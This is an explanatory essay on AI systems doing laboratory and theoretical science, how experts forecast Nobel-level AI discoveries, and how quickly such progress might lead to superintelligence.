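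Interpreting the results can be harder to automate than running the experiments. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Google DeepMind gave a self-driving laboratory 57 materials to make, and it made 36 of them, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and colleagues then argued that the software had misread its X-ray measurements and that none of the materials was new.

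### A closed loop for yeast

King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has since added language models to the robot scientist. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe a system that studies how nutrients affect yeast under chemical stress:

1. It starts with a database of about 60,000 recorded relationships, such as which mutant strains grow badly in which chemicals.
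2. A program searches the database for logical rules that pick out groups of strains. One rule picks out strains with low resistance to lithium.
3. A statistical model links the rules to measurements of the amino acids inside the cells. Strains with low resistance to lithium contained less arginine, so adding arginine might protect yeast from lithium. This step produced 1,933 hypotheses.
4. Language models design an experiment for a chosen hypothesis and turn it into instructions for the laboratory's machines.
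5. The machines grow the yeast and measure its growth and chemical contents. They also test a second amino acid as a control, to check that the effect is specific to the first.
6. The results go into a database, where the system can use them to form or test other hypotheses.

The system tested nine hypotheses, mostly the highest-ranked ones for particular amino acids.

| Substance added | Source of stress | Predicted effect on resistance | Observed effect |
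|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Lower | Lower |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Lower | Lower |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | Higher | Higher |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Lower | Higher |
| Glutamine | Acetic acid | Higher | Lower |
| Lysine | Concentrated sugar | Lower | Higher |
| Arginine | Lithium | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Lactic acid | Higher | No clear change |
| Proline | Formic acid | Lower | No clear change |

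Three predictions were right, three were the opposite of what happened, and three experiments found no clear effect, so the predictions were about as good as guessing. The experiments were still useful because they found several interactions that were new to biologists. For example, yeast grew less than half as well with caffeine as without it, and extra arginine made the caffeine more harmful.

The aminoadipate result best demonstrates the loop. When glutamate did not behave as predicted with formic acid, the system analysed the chemical measurements from that experiment and ranked substances by how well they predicted growth. It then tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked substance the laboratory had in stock. Aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because each substance is toxic by itself. The system needed no new experiment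 for the last hypothesis in the table because it had already used proline with formic acid as a control.

People set the scope of the research, prepared chemical solutions and checked that the proposed experiments were safe. They also carried some plates between machines and copied files between computers that weren't connected. They didn't have to supply any of the hypotheses, so the system was highly autonomous within a narrow subject. But the finding that arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast isn't important enough to win a prize.

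### Co-Scientist's tournament of hypotheses

On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on two systems with more medical aims. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's Co-Scientist, which runs on Gemini models. A scientist gives it a research goal, and several agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and improve the best ones. The system picks the best through a tournament in which the agents debate hypotheses against each other.

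The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If hypotheses A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400))

After each debate between two hypotheses, the winner gains points and the loser drops points, with a larger change if the result was a surprise. A hypothesis rated 200 points above its opponent should win 76% of the time. This sorts a long list efficiently, but the ratings are based on a language model's judgments of which ideas are more convincing, so an idea that wins every debate can still fail in the laboratory.

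In one test, Co-Scientist looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Human researchers picked five drugs from its list, and three worked against the cancer in cell tests, according to Geekweek's *Cyfrowi chemicy z intuicją. Agenci AI drastycznie skracają odkrywanie leków*. Some of the credit belongs to the people who chose the five. The result would also mean more if specialists had picked five drugs without AI for comparison. Many substances that kill cancer cells in a dish later fail in patients.

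In another test, Stanford researchers used Co-Scientist to identify vorinostat, an approved cancer drug, as a possible treatment for liver fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the liver. They tried it on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown in a laboratory. Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the drug reduced one set of changes in how the cells package their DNA by 91%. This is encouraging because a growth signal involved in scarring causes these changes, but it is not a 91% reduction in scarring. Organoids also lack the immune system and blood supply that a patient has.

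Co-Scientist also took a few days to reach a conclusion about antibiotic resistance that a team of biologists had spent years working towards and had not yet published. José Penadés, who led the team, told New Scientist in 2025 that the pieces of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together. The result was therefore a success for Swanson's kind of discovery, and the biologists' own experiments confirmed it unusually well.

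Google calls its approach "scientist in the loop" because researchers regularly direct the system. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) points out that both Nature papers used only biological data and mostly simple hypotheses of the form "this drug will work for that disease".

### Robin and a drug for blindness

The other system, Robin, comes from the non-profit FutureHouse and does more of the reasoning itself. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2026) reports that Robin proposed hypotheses, chose an experimental strategy, analysed the data and suggested further experiments. People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness.

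Robin suggested helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye clear away waste, and picked out ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, for this. After laboratory tests supported the idea, Robin proposed measuring which genes the drug affected. It found increased activity in ABCA1, a gene for a pump that removes fats from cells, which might explain how the drug works. According to Geekweek, Robin produced all the hypotheses, analyses and graphs in the paper, while people did the laboratory work.

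If a person does experiments on an AI's instructions, the idea is still the AI's, so Robin has a better claim to autonomy than Co-Scientist in the leukaemia test. The medical evidence is equally early, since a drug that helps cells in a dish may not save anyone's sight. If ripasudil worked in patients, the discovery would be valuable, but a second use for an existing drug would be an unusual reason for a Nobel Prize.

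### A new reaction in a robotic laboratory

Chemists can test an idea faster than doctors can. In a laboratory built by the Polish company Molecule.one, an AI system called Maria plans large sets of tiny reactions, and robots carry them out. In a project announced in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed adding a mild oxidant to an unreliable reaction that drug chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. Maria ran 10,080 reactions, and the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, according to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*. Human chemists then repeated 14 of the reactions by hand and got better yields in 11. OpenAI acknowledges that people also wrote the prompts and chose which proposal to pursue.

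A second project, with Google DeepMind, began on 2 October and gave the AI more freedom. The team asked Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Maria to find a promising new reaction that could take place in a single container. Within three days they had proposed removing one nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain such structures.

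Maria planned 384 experiments in half an hour, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots ran the experiments, but the nitrogen atom stayed in place. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had foreseen. But one experiment that the AI had planned without one of these ingredients worked. The chemists and the AI used this clue to plan another 96 experiments, of which 37 succeeded. In the last round, six out of seven reactions worked in a single container.

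The project took 31 days and made 52 compounds, 39 of which had no exact match in two large commercial catalogues, according to Inc. Russia. The method uses a reagent that costs less than a tenth as much as the specialised alternative. However, the 39 compounds aren't necessarily useful, and nobody has yet tested the method on an industrial scale.

This is the best example so far of an AI choosing its own direction in laboratory science. The researchers asked for a new reaction, and the AI decided which one would be worth having. But people worked out why the first attempt had failed and caught the AI misreading papers it cited. Diagnosing failures is a large part of experimental research, so Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* is right to call the work "near-autonomous".

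### A proposed theory of quantum gravity

Physics has produced a far more ambitious claim, with much less evidence. Physicists have tried for decades to combine general relativity, which describes gravity, with quantum mechanics, which describes matter and the other forces. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a model that solved quantum gravity and explained how it had done so would count as AGI. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

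Fourteen months later Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, published a proposal that he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts with two events, one later than the other. Light spreading out from the first and light converging on the second enclose a region called a causal diamond. The theory is built in three steps:

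1. Solve Einstein's equations on the boundary of the diamond, which leaves only the quantities that are free to vary.
2. Replace these with quantum quantities, without assuming a fixed background of space and time.
3. Join neighbouring diamonds by adding up the contributions of every quantum state that their shared boundary can have.

The usual approach treats gravity as small ripples on a fixed background and expands each calculation in powers of the gravitational constant *G*. The terms often turn out to be infinite. Chandrasekaran gets a finite answer for the creation and destruction of a pair of gravitons, the quantum particles of gravity, by doing the sum before expanding it. A much simpler calculation illustrates why the order can matter:

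∫₁^∞ d*k* / [*k*(1 + *Gk*)] = ln(1 + 1/*G*)

The answer is finite for any *G* above zero. But anyone who first expands 1/(1 + *Gk*) as 1 − *Gk* + … has to integrate 1/*k* from 1 to infinity, and that integral is infinite.

The theory also reproduces the accepted result that a black hole's entropy, a count of its possible internal states, is a quarter of its horizon's area in natural units. At low energies the theory reduces to Einstein's equations with small quantum corrections. Any theory of quantum gravity must pass these checks, but they compare it with earlier theory, not with observations.

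In October Chandrasekaran explained how he divides work with AI, using a different project as his example. According to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026), the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges the results, while the AI develops calculations, explores alternatives and checks arguments. The work on quantum gravity took several months and about 400 million tokens, and OpenAI provided the computing power. Because this was a close collaboration, even a complete success would not show that AI could do such work alone.

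### The dispute over the preprint

Altman congratulated Chandrasekaran, but several physicists were scathing. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the paper had not solved any of the serious problems of quantum gravity. He had also asked Claude to review the paper, and Claude found more than ten problems, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, called it a "publicity stunt". The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was more impressed by the amount of work in the paper, which he thought would have taken years without AI.

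Some of these people have interests in the outcome: Altman's company sells the model, and Oppenheim supports a rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out. The technical objections matter more. In general relativity, physical laws cannot depend on the choice of coordinates. A critic cited in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) objects that the paper takes this symmetry as an axiom and never proves that a consistent quantum theory can satisfy all its axioms. The paper also uses the symmetry to argue that a causal diamond has a finite number of quantum states, so one of its main results would be undermined if the symmetry failed. Xataka adds that the paper covers only empty space, describes one of its steps as heuristic and predicts nothing that anyone can currently measure.

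The missing prediction is the greatest obstacle to a prize. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist a few days before the preprint appeared, argues that a theory can be mathematically perfect and still describe some other universe. General relativity explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit and also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, which astronomers confirmed during an eclipse in 1919. Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize for his theory that black holes give off radiation, which nobody had observed when he died in 2018.

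In *AI and Chiral Fermions*, however, Woit wrote with interest about an AI-assisted result by Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist who was visiting OpenAI. Physicists often calculate by replacing continuous space and time with a grid, but for fifty years they have struggled to do this for the weak nuclear force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. Martin Lüscher solved a simpler case in 1998. Craig proposed a way to extend Lüscher's solution, and GPT-6 Astra led the proof and carried out checks in Lean. Craig's claim is narrower than Chandrasekaran's but much easier for others to check.

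### Why experiments are slower than proofs

An AI can produce hypotheses far faster than a laboratory can test them. The Chalmers system tested fewer than 0.5% of its 1,933 hypotheses. Molecule.one's AI planned 384 reactions in 30 minutes, but running and analysing them took about six days. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker can reject a wrong step almost at once.

When AI speeds up the early stages of research, the delay moves to testing and checking. A longer list of untested hypotheses could help if it contains better ideas, but somebody still has to choose among them.

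The delay largely disappears when a computer can score the results. Google's Empirical Research Assistance, which also appeared in Nature in May, writes thousands of versions of a scientific program and keeps those that score best. Tech Times reports that 14 of the system's models forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nobody can score a new drug this way, because the data do not exist until patients have taken it.

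Experiments also give wrong answers. Suppose a test detects 80% of true hypotheses but also passes 5% of false ones. The share of positive results that are wrong then depends on how good the hypotheses were to begin with:

| Hypotheses that are true | Wrong among those that pass once | Wrong among those that pass twice |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 36% | 3% |
| 1% | 86% | 28% |

An AI that generates many long shots therefore makes replication more important. The second test has to be independent, because a contaminated chemical or faulty instrument will produce the same mistake twice. In chemistry, a real result may also fail elsewhere. Molecule.one (2025) notes that reactions often fail even for experts, and that most published conditions do not transfer cleanly.

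Progress is slowest in medicine. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a biological target for a lung disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. The company started the project around 2019 and published the results of a 71-patient trial in 2025. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres in those on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. This is much better evidence than a test on cells, but the trial was small and mainly designed to study safety. Finding out whether the drug helps patients live longer will take larger and longer trials. Faster AI would shorten the design stage, but not the time needed to follow patients in a trial.

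### The strongest candidate for a prize

None of the laboratory results is a convincing candidate for a Nobel Prize yet. Molecule.one's reaction is new and reasonably well tested, but chemists publish many useful reactions. Ripasudil and vorinostat could become more important if they help patients. Chandrasekaran's theory would easily be important enough if it were right, but experts doubt that it is even a complete theory.

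The best candidate in a subject with a Nobel Prize is probably OpenAI's proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory makes mathematical sense. The proof concerns a central theory of physics, and experts have accepted it, but they complained that it left out credit for earlier human work, which would make it harder to argue that the AI deserved the prize. A more basic objection is that physicists learn nothing new about nature from the proof.

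That doesn't necessarily rule out a prize. Gerardus 't Hooft and Martinus Veltman shared the 1999 physics prize largely for putting the theory of the weak and electromagnetic forces on a firmer mathematical footing. But their work also let physicists calculate quantities that experiments could measure, and estimate the top quark's mass before anyone had detected the particle. Physicists could already calculate with Yang–Mills theory before OpenAI's proof, so a Nobel committee would have less reason to reward the proof.

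## When did forecasters expect these milestones, and in what order?

In a 2009 survey of a small group of AI specialists, the median date for Nobel-quality science by a machine was 2045. Forecasts made since then range from 2027 to never. They differ partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of AI, and partly because many of them were answering different questions.

### The AGI-09 survey

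Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. They asked when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged about nine), do Nobel-quality scientific work and become superhuman. For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the years by which they thought it 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% likely. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), which gives the full results, reports that participants disagreed strongly about both the dates and the order.

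The first three medians below are the ones that Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, quote from the survey.

| Milestone | Median date for a 50% chance | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | Met for written work by about 2023 |
| Turing test | 2040 | Met in 2025, in short conversations |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | Arguably met in mathematics, but not in the laboratory |
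| Superhuman AI | No later than the 2040s | Not met |

The last date comes from a count of the best guesses in a blog post about the survey, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010). Eleven of the 21 participants expected superhuman AI by the 2040s and nine answered "never", so the median answer fell in the 2040s or earlier.

The typical participant's forecast was therefore about seven years too late for schoolwork and 15 years too late for the Turing test. But about 42% of the participants correctly expected an AI to pass the Turing test within ten to 20 years. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives the group's median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance as 2020 and 2075, so 2025 was early but within that range.

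A third of the participants expected Nobel-quality science by the 2020s. According to destinyland's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*, a post on the technology site Slashdot, five people expected superhuman AI in the same period. Those five expected the two to arrive almost together, so for them Nobel-level science was hardly a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Nine answered "never". Most of the group thought a machine could do the work of a Nobel laureate, but they were split on whether it could ever go much further.

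### Could Nobel-level science come before the Turing test?

The participants' only agreement about the order was that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones. The median forecasts put schoolwork first, then conversation, then science, much as a child develops. But several participants expected a different order, and *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010), a magazine article about the survey, gives some of their reasons.

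One participant argued that passing the Turing test takes the same kinds of intelligence as Nobel-quality science, plus the ability to fake human irrationality and emotion. Another said that people get bored, lose concentration and think about sex, all of which probably make them worse at science. To pass for a person, a very capable machine would have to hide some of its abilities, and nobody had a good reason to spend money on teaching it to do that.

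A language model passed the Turing test first. The argument failed because models learn from text that people wrote, so they pick up human habits of speech in training without developers putting great effort into adding them. Instead, developers have had to train models to stop claiming human experiences.

The argument is stronger for a harder version of the test. The participant who had mentioned boredom and sex wrote in an April 2010 blog post, also titled *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, that he had always imagined judges who understood psychiatry, the brain and AI. AI Impacts reports that when participants asked Baum and colleagues which version they meant, the researchers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. The 2025 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen used five-minute conversations.

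It is much less clear that a current model could fool expert judges for an hour. The judges could show it a picture of coffee mugs and ask how many were steaming, or ask it to prove an obscure conjecture and become suspicious if it succeeded. AI may well have reached Nobel-level work in mathematics before passing this version of the test.

Another participant said a machine might pass a third-grade exam early through progress in language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grade child. This prediction has held up well, since language models passed such exams years before they could reliably answer simple questions about pictures.

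### Who was asked

Of the 21 participants, 11 were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others led or did research at companies and independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. Seventeen were working on AI. They had thought about the subject more than most people, but they had also chosen to attend a conference on building human-level AI, which few people would do if they thought it was centuries away.

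According to the blog post about strict judges, a well-designed project costing $2 billion to $4 billion could almost certainly achieve human-level AI in ten years.

A poll at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research had given very different results. Of those who answered, 41% said that machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. "Every aspect" is a stricter condition than any of the first three milestones of 2009, so the wording explains some of the difference. But when later surveys put the same question to different groups, the answers also varied by group.

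In 2012 and 2013, 170 people told Müller and Bostrom when they expected a machine to be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. People from conferences on artificial general intelligence gave a median of 2040, and a group drawn from the 100 most cited AI researchers gave 2050. The groups differed far more on whether superintelligence would follow within 30 years, which the conference group gave a 90% chance and the most cited researchers gave 50%. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) found that people surveyed in 2018 at a conference on human-level AI also gave earlier dates than people at two mainstream AI conferences, and were more certain of them.

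The 2009 group was optimistic partly because optimists were more likely to attend. Even so, they were too cautious about the milestones that AI has since met, and mainstream researchers were generally more cautious still.

The group also misjudged how much money would help. Baum and colleagues asked participants to imagine $100 billion a year of extra funding (a typing error made this $1 billion on some forms), and the predicted dates moved by only a few years. Participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and some feared that so much money would attract people who cared more about getting rich. Language models later improved largely because companies trained them on more text with far more computing power, which has been extremely expensive.

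### Surveys of mainstream AI researchers

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI. For the first, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers in 2016 and received 352 replies. They asked about 32 specific achievements and about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

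None of the 32 items was "understanding the internet", and no well-known survey seems to have asked about it. The closest items were about answering questions from the web, such as an AI that could answer any easily searchable factual question better than an expert who also had internet access. Researchers' median forecasts for these items were within about ten years, or by around 2026. This was a good forecast, since an AI with a search tool can now do roughly what the items described.

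The same researchers did much worse at forecasting progress in mathematics. They thought it would be more than 40 years before there was an even chance of an AI that could routinely prove theorems good enough for top journals and also come up with those theorems itself. Ten years later, AI had proved hundreds of results that mathematicians had wanted for decades. But people had posed the problems in all of the best-known cases, so the forecast could still be right about coming up with the theorems.

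Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the 2016 forecasts with events, says it is "hard and subjective" to determine exactly when AI first achieved something. Combining two achievements in one item makes this harder. The combined item would also not show whether a forecaster was badly wrong about proofs but right about choosing problems.

Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of full automation. The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at all jobs, which should mean much the same thing, the median was about 120 years, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Forecasts can also change quickly when the wording stays the same. AI Impacts lists a median date for human-level AI of 2060 from its 2022 survey and 2047 from its 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT.

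### When will an AI win a Nobel Prize?

Metaculus, a website that scores volunteers' forecasts, has a question that seems to test the second milestone directly, *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022). When 67 people had forecast, the median answer was December 2045, and they gave an 18.7% chance to a date after 2199. When 70 people had forecast, the median was December 2041, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from June 2030 to 2088.

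These dates depend on the usual delay before a prize and on whether the awarding bodies change the rules that exclude machines, as well as on when AI will be good enough. A forecaster who is certain that AI will make a prizewinning discovery by 2030 might still answer "after 2199".

The delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize is itself hard to predict. Metaculus user citizen (2021) asked a similar question in *When will a Nobel Prize be awarded for COVID19-related accomplishments?*, and the median forecast was August 2027. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won the medicine prize in October 2023 for work behind the mRNA vaccines. The award came 18 years after their main discovery in 2005, but less than three years after the vaccines proved its value. An AI's discovery might also win quickly if its benefits were that obvious.

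In October 2025, Ross King told Nature that the question was whether AI would take "50 years or 10" to become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, which gives a range from 2035 to 2075. Sam Rodriques expected a Nobel-worthy discovery "by 2030 at the latest", most likely in materials science or in treating diseases such as Parkinson's or Alzheimer's. That date is hard to reconcile with the length of drug trials, because a treatment for Alzheimer's would probably have to be in trials already for anyone to know by 2030 that it deserved a prize. A discovery in materials science is more likely by then, because a laboratory can make and measure a new material in days.

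In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that people and AI working together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). That is a much easier target than a discovery by an AI alone. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November, which fulfilled the prediction if mathematics counts. If the work has to be in a subject with a Nobel Prize, the prediction still had about six months left.

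In March 2025, Anthropic had made a bolder forecast, telling the US government that it expected AI systems to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology and engineering, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* was sceptical. By December 2026, AI had reached that level on well-defined problems in mathematics and computer science. In biology, it was still proposing new uses for existing drugs, while people did the laboratory work.

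### The expert panel and the Millennium Prize problems

The most carefully worded forecast in this area concerns mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, set up a panel of more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry, together with 60 superforecasters. One question was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

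Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. For 2040, the experts' median was 60%, but a quarter of them gave 30% or less and another quarter gave at least 81%.

Under the rules, "substantially help" means that five specialists in the relevant field would agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises the solution, at least two years after publication, so a solution published after 2025 would be too late for the 2027 deadline. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster on the panel, thought this definition of "solve" decisive and put the chance for 2027 at 2%.

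Mayland's forecast for 2030 was 40%, twice the panel's median. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems since the prizes began in 2000, and most of the problems were much older than that, so he started from a record that suggested very slow progress. But in early 2025 Demis Hassabis had said that Google DeepMind might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was reliable or was promoting his company, and decided to give the remark a lot of weight, more than other forecasters had. He also considered that a problem people find extremely hard might be easier for a machine.

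Hassabis had the date about right, since solutions came in the autumn of 2026, but they came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The panel's 20% figure combines a forecast of whether AI will solve a problem in time with a forecast of whether the Clay Mathematics Institute will recognise the solution by the end of 2030. A panellist who gave a timely solution a 40% chance, and recognition of that solution a 50% chance, would answer 20%. The published medians don't show how many panellists reasoned this way.

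### Probabilities and shares of people

The institute misreported the results of another of its questions. The question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI finishes years of research in days or weeks and develops new cures for cancer on its own. The panellists predicted what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best description of what had happened. The average predicted share for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

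Critics pointed out in November 2025 that these are different quantities. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, a panellist who was certain that progress would fall just short of the rapid scenario might still expect 23% of colleagues to choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report in December 2025. The mistake did not affect the Millennium Prize question, where panellists gave a probability directly.

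Two polls published by Anthropic in October 2026 also reported shares of people rather than probabilities. In August, 91% of the 1,334 Anthropic employees who took part expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of 10,980 US adults, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*. If every employee thought the chance was only 55%, all of them might still say they expected it.

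About a quarter of both the employees and the public thought that an AI could already design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional. But nine in ten employees expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030* concludes that the employees' early access to new models cannot explain this gap, because that access should have affected their view of the present too.

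That conclusion is too strong. Someone who has watched several unreleased models improve may have learned more about the speed of progress than about what the latest model can do. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, gives a related reason for publishing the results. He thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens at Anthropic may happen elsewhere later.

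But Anthropic's employees, like the people at AGI-09, are a selected group. People who doubt that AI will soon make great discoveries are less likely to apply to work there, and employees benefit if investors believe it will. The poll is good evidence of what the people building these systems believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

Public opinion was moving toward their view. In the polling company's September survey of 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen to 44%. The survey took place before OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

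### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters usually score a probability with the Brier rule. If *p* is the probability and the outcome *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

(*o* − *p*)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and a completely wrong one scores 1. The table applies the rule to the Millennium Prize question for 2030.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
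|---|---|---|
| Panel median, 20% | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland, 40% | (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Even chance, 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In 2026, AI did what the question was about, so the panel's natural score is 0.64, far worse than a coin toss would have scored. But the question is still formally open. To meet the 2030 deadline, a suitable outlet has to publish a solution by the end of 2028, and the institute then has to act promptly. In the only earlier case, the Poincaré conjecture, recognition came seven years after publication. A similar delay would push recognition of the Riemann proof beyond 2030, and the panel would get an excellent score of 0.04 despite having been much too cautious about AI.

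Even a score of 0.64 would prove little by itself, because events to which a good forecaster gives a 20% chance should happen one time in five, and this may have been one of those times. Mayland gave the event twice the probability that the panel did, so this result should only double the odds that his view of AI was the better one. Ten independent results of the same kind would multiply the odds by about a thousand.

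Forecasters have underestimated AI in several other cases. Only 23% of the panel's experts expected AI to saturate the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2030, and AI saturated its hardest tier in September 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to take decades longer to prove theorems than it did, and forecasters in 2021 underestimated its scores on an easier mathematics test. These misses are good evidence that forecasters have expected too little of AI in mathematics, but weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses would be, because they could all have come from one error about how fast models would learn to reason in a field where computers can check the answers.

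This error may not carry over to laboratory science, where faster reasoning does not shorten a clinical trial. How Rodriques's forecast for 2030 and King's earliest date of 2035 turn out will be a more direct test of this than any result in mathematics.

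## What would passing these milestones imply about superintelligence?

AI research is done on computers, so slow clinical trials would not hold it back. Developers could use an AI that does Nobel-level science to help design a better AI, then use that one to help design the next. If each round is quick, superintelligence could follow Nobel-level research within a few years, or even months. If computing power, experiments and people's decisions limit the speed, it could take decades.

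Understanding the whole internet would imply much less about superintelligence than doing Nobel-level science would. AI can already find and explain most of what people have published online, and superintelligence did not immediately follow. A machine that reads well can absorb existing text very quickly, but it gains that knowledge only once. Apart from connections people have overlooked, the text contains only what they already know, so further progress has to come from new research.

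### The case for a short gap

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up existing methods with more computing power, or researchers could find a fundamentally better method. Large groups of AIs could achieve together what none could alone. Or, in what researchers call recursive self-improvement, AI could speed up AI research and so produce better AI, which would speed up the research further. These routes could operate at the same time.

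A human laureate takes decades to train, and nobody can make a second one. Developers can copy an AI complete with everything it has learned, and can pass on what one copy learns to the others. Amodei imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Even the low end of that range comes close to Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence, ten years' work by tens of thousands of experts done about ten times faster:

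1. Ten thousand experts do 100,000 years of work in ten years.
2. A million copies at ten times human speed do 10 million years of work in a year, so they would match the experts' total in about four days.
3. They could not finish the project in four days, because many steps depend on earlier ones. A sequence of steps that takes people ten years would take the copies one year, however many copies there were.
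4. One year is about what the standard requires.

On this reasoning, superintelligence might need no further breakthrough, only a very large number of well-coordinated copies. Coordination is the weak point because copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots, so a million of them may all miss an idea that one unusual expert in 10,000 would have had. The calculation also assumes that the project consists entirely of thinking.

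Running so many copies would be expensive at first. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, repeating OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which reportedly cost $15 million, would cost less than $4,000 six years later.

### Speeding up part of the work

Suppose the next advance in AI would take people 12 months: six months of thinking and programming, four of running experiments on computers, and two of waiting for managers to make decisions. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only some of these steps.

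| What AI changes | Thinking and programming | Experiments | Decisions | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 0.6 | 4 | 2 | 6.6 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 0.06 | 4 | 2 | 6.06 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster, and half the experiments are enough | 0.06 | 2 | 2 | 4.06 |

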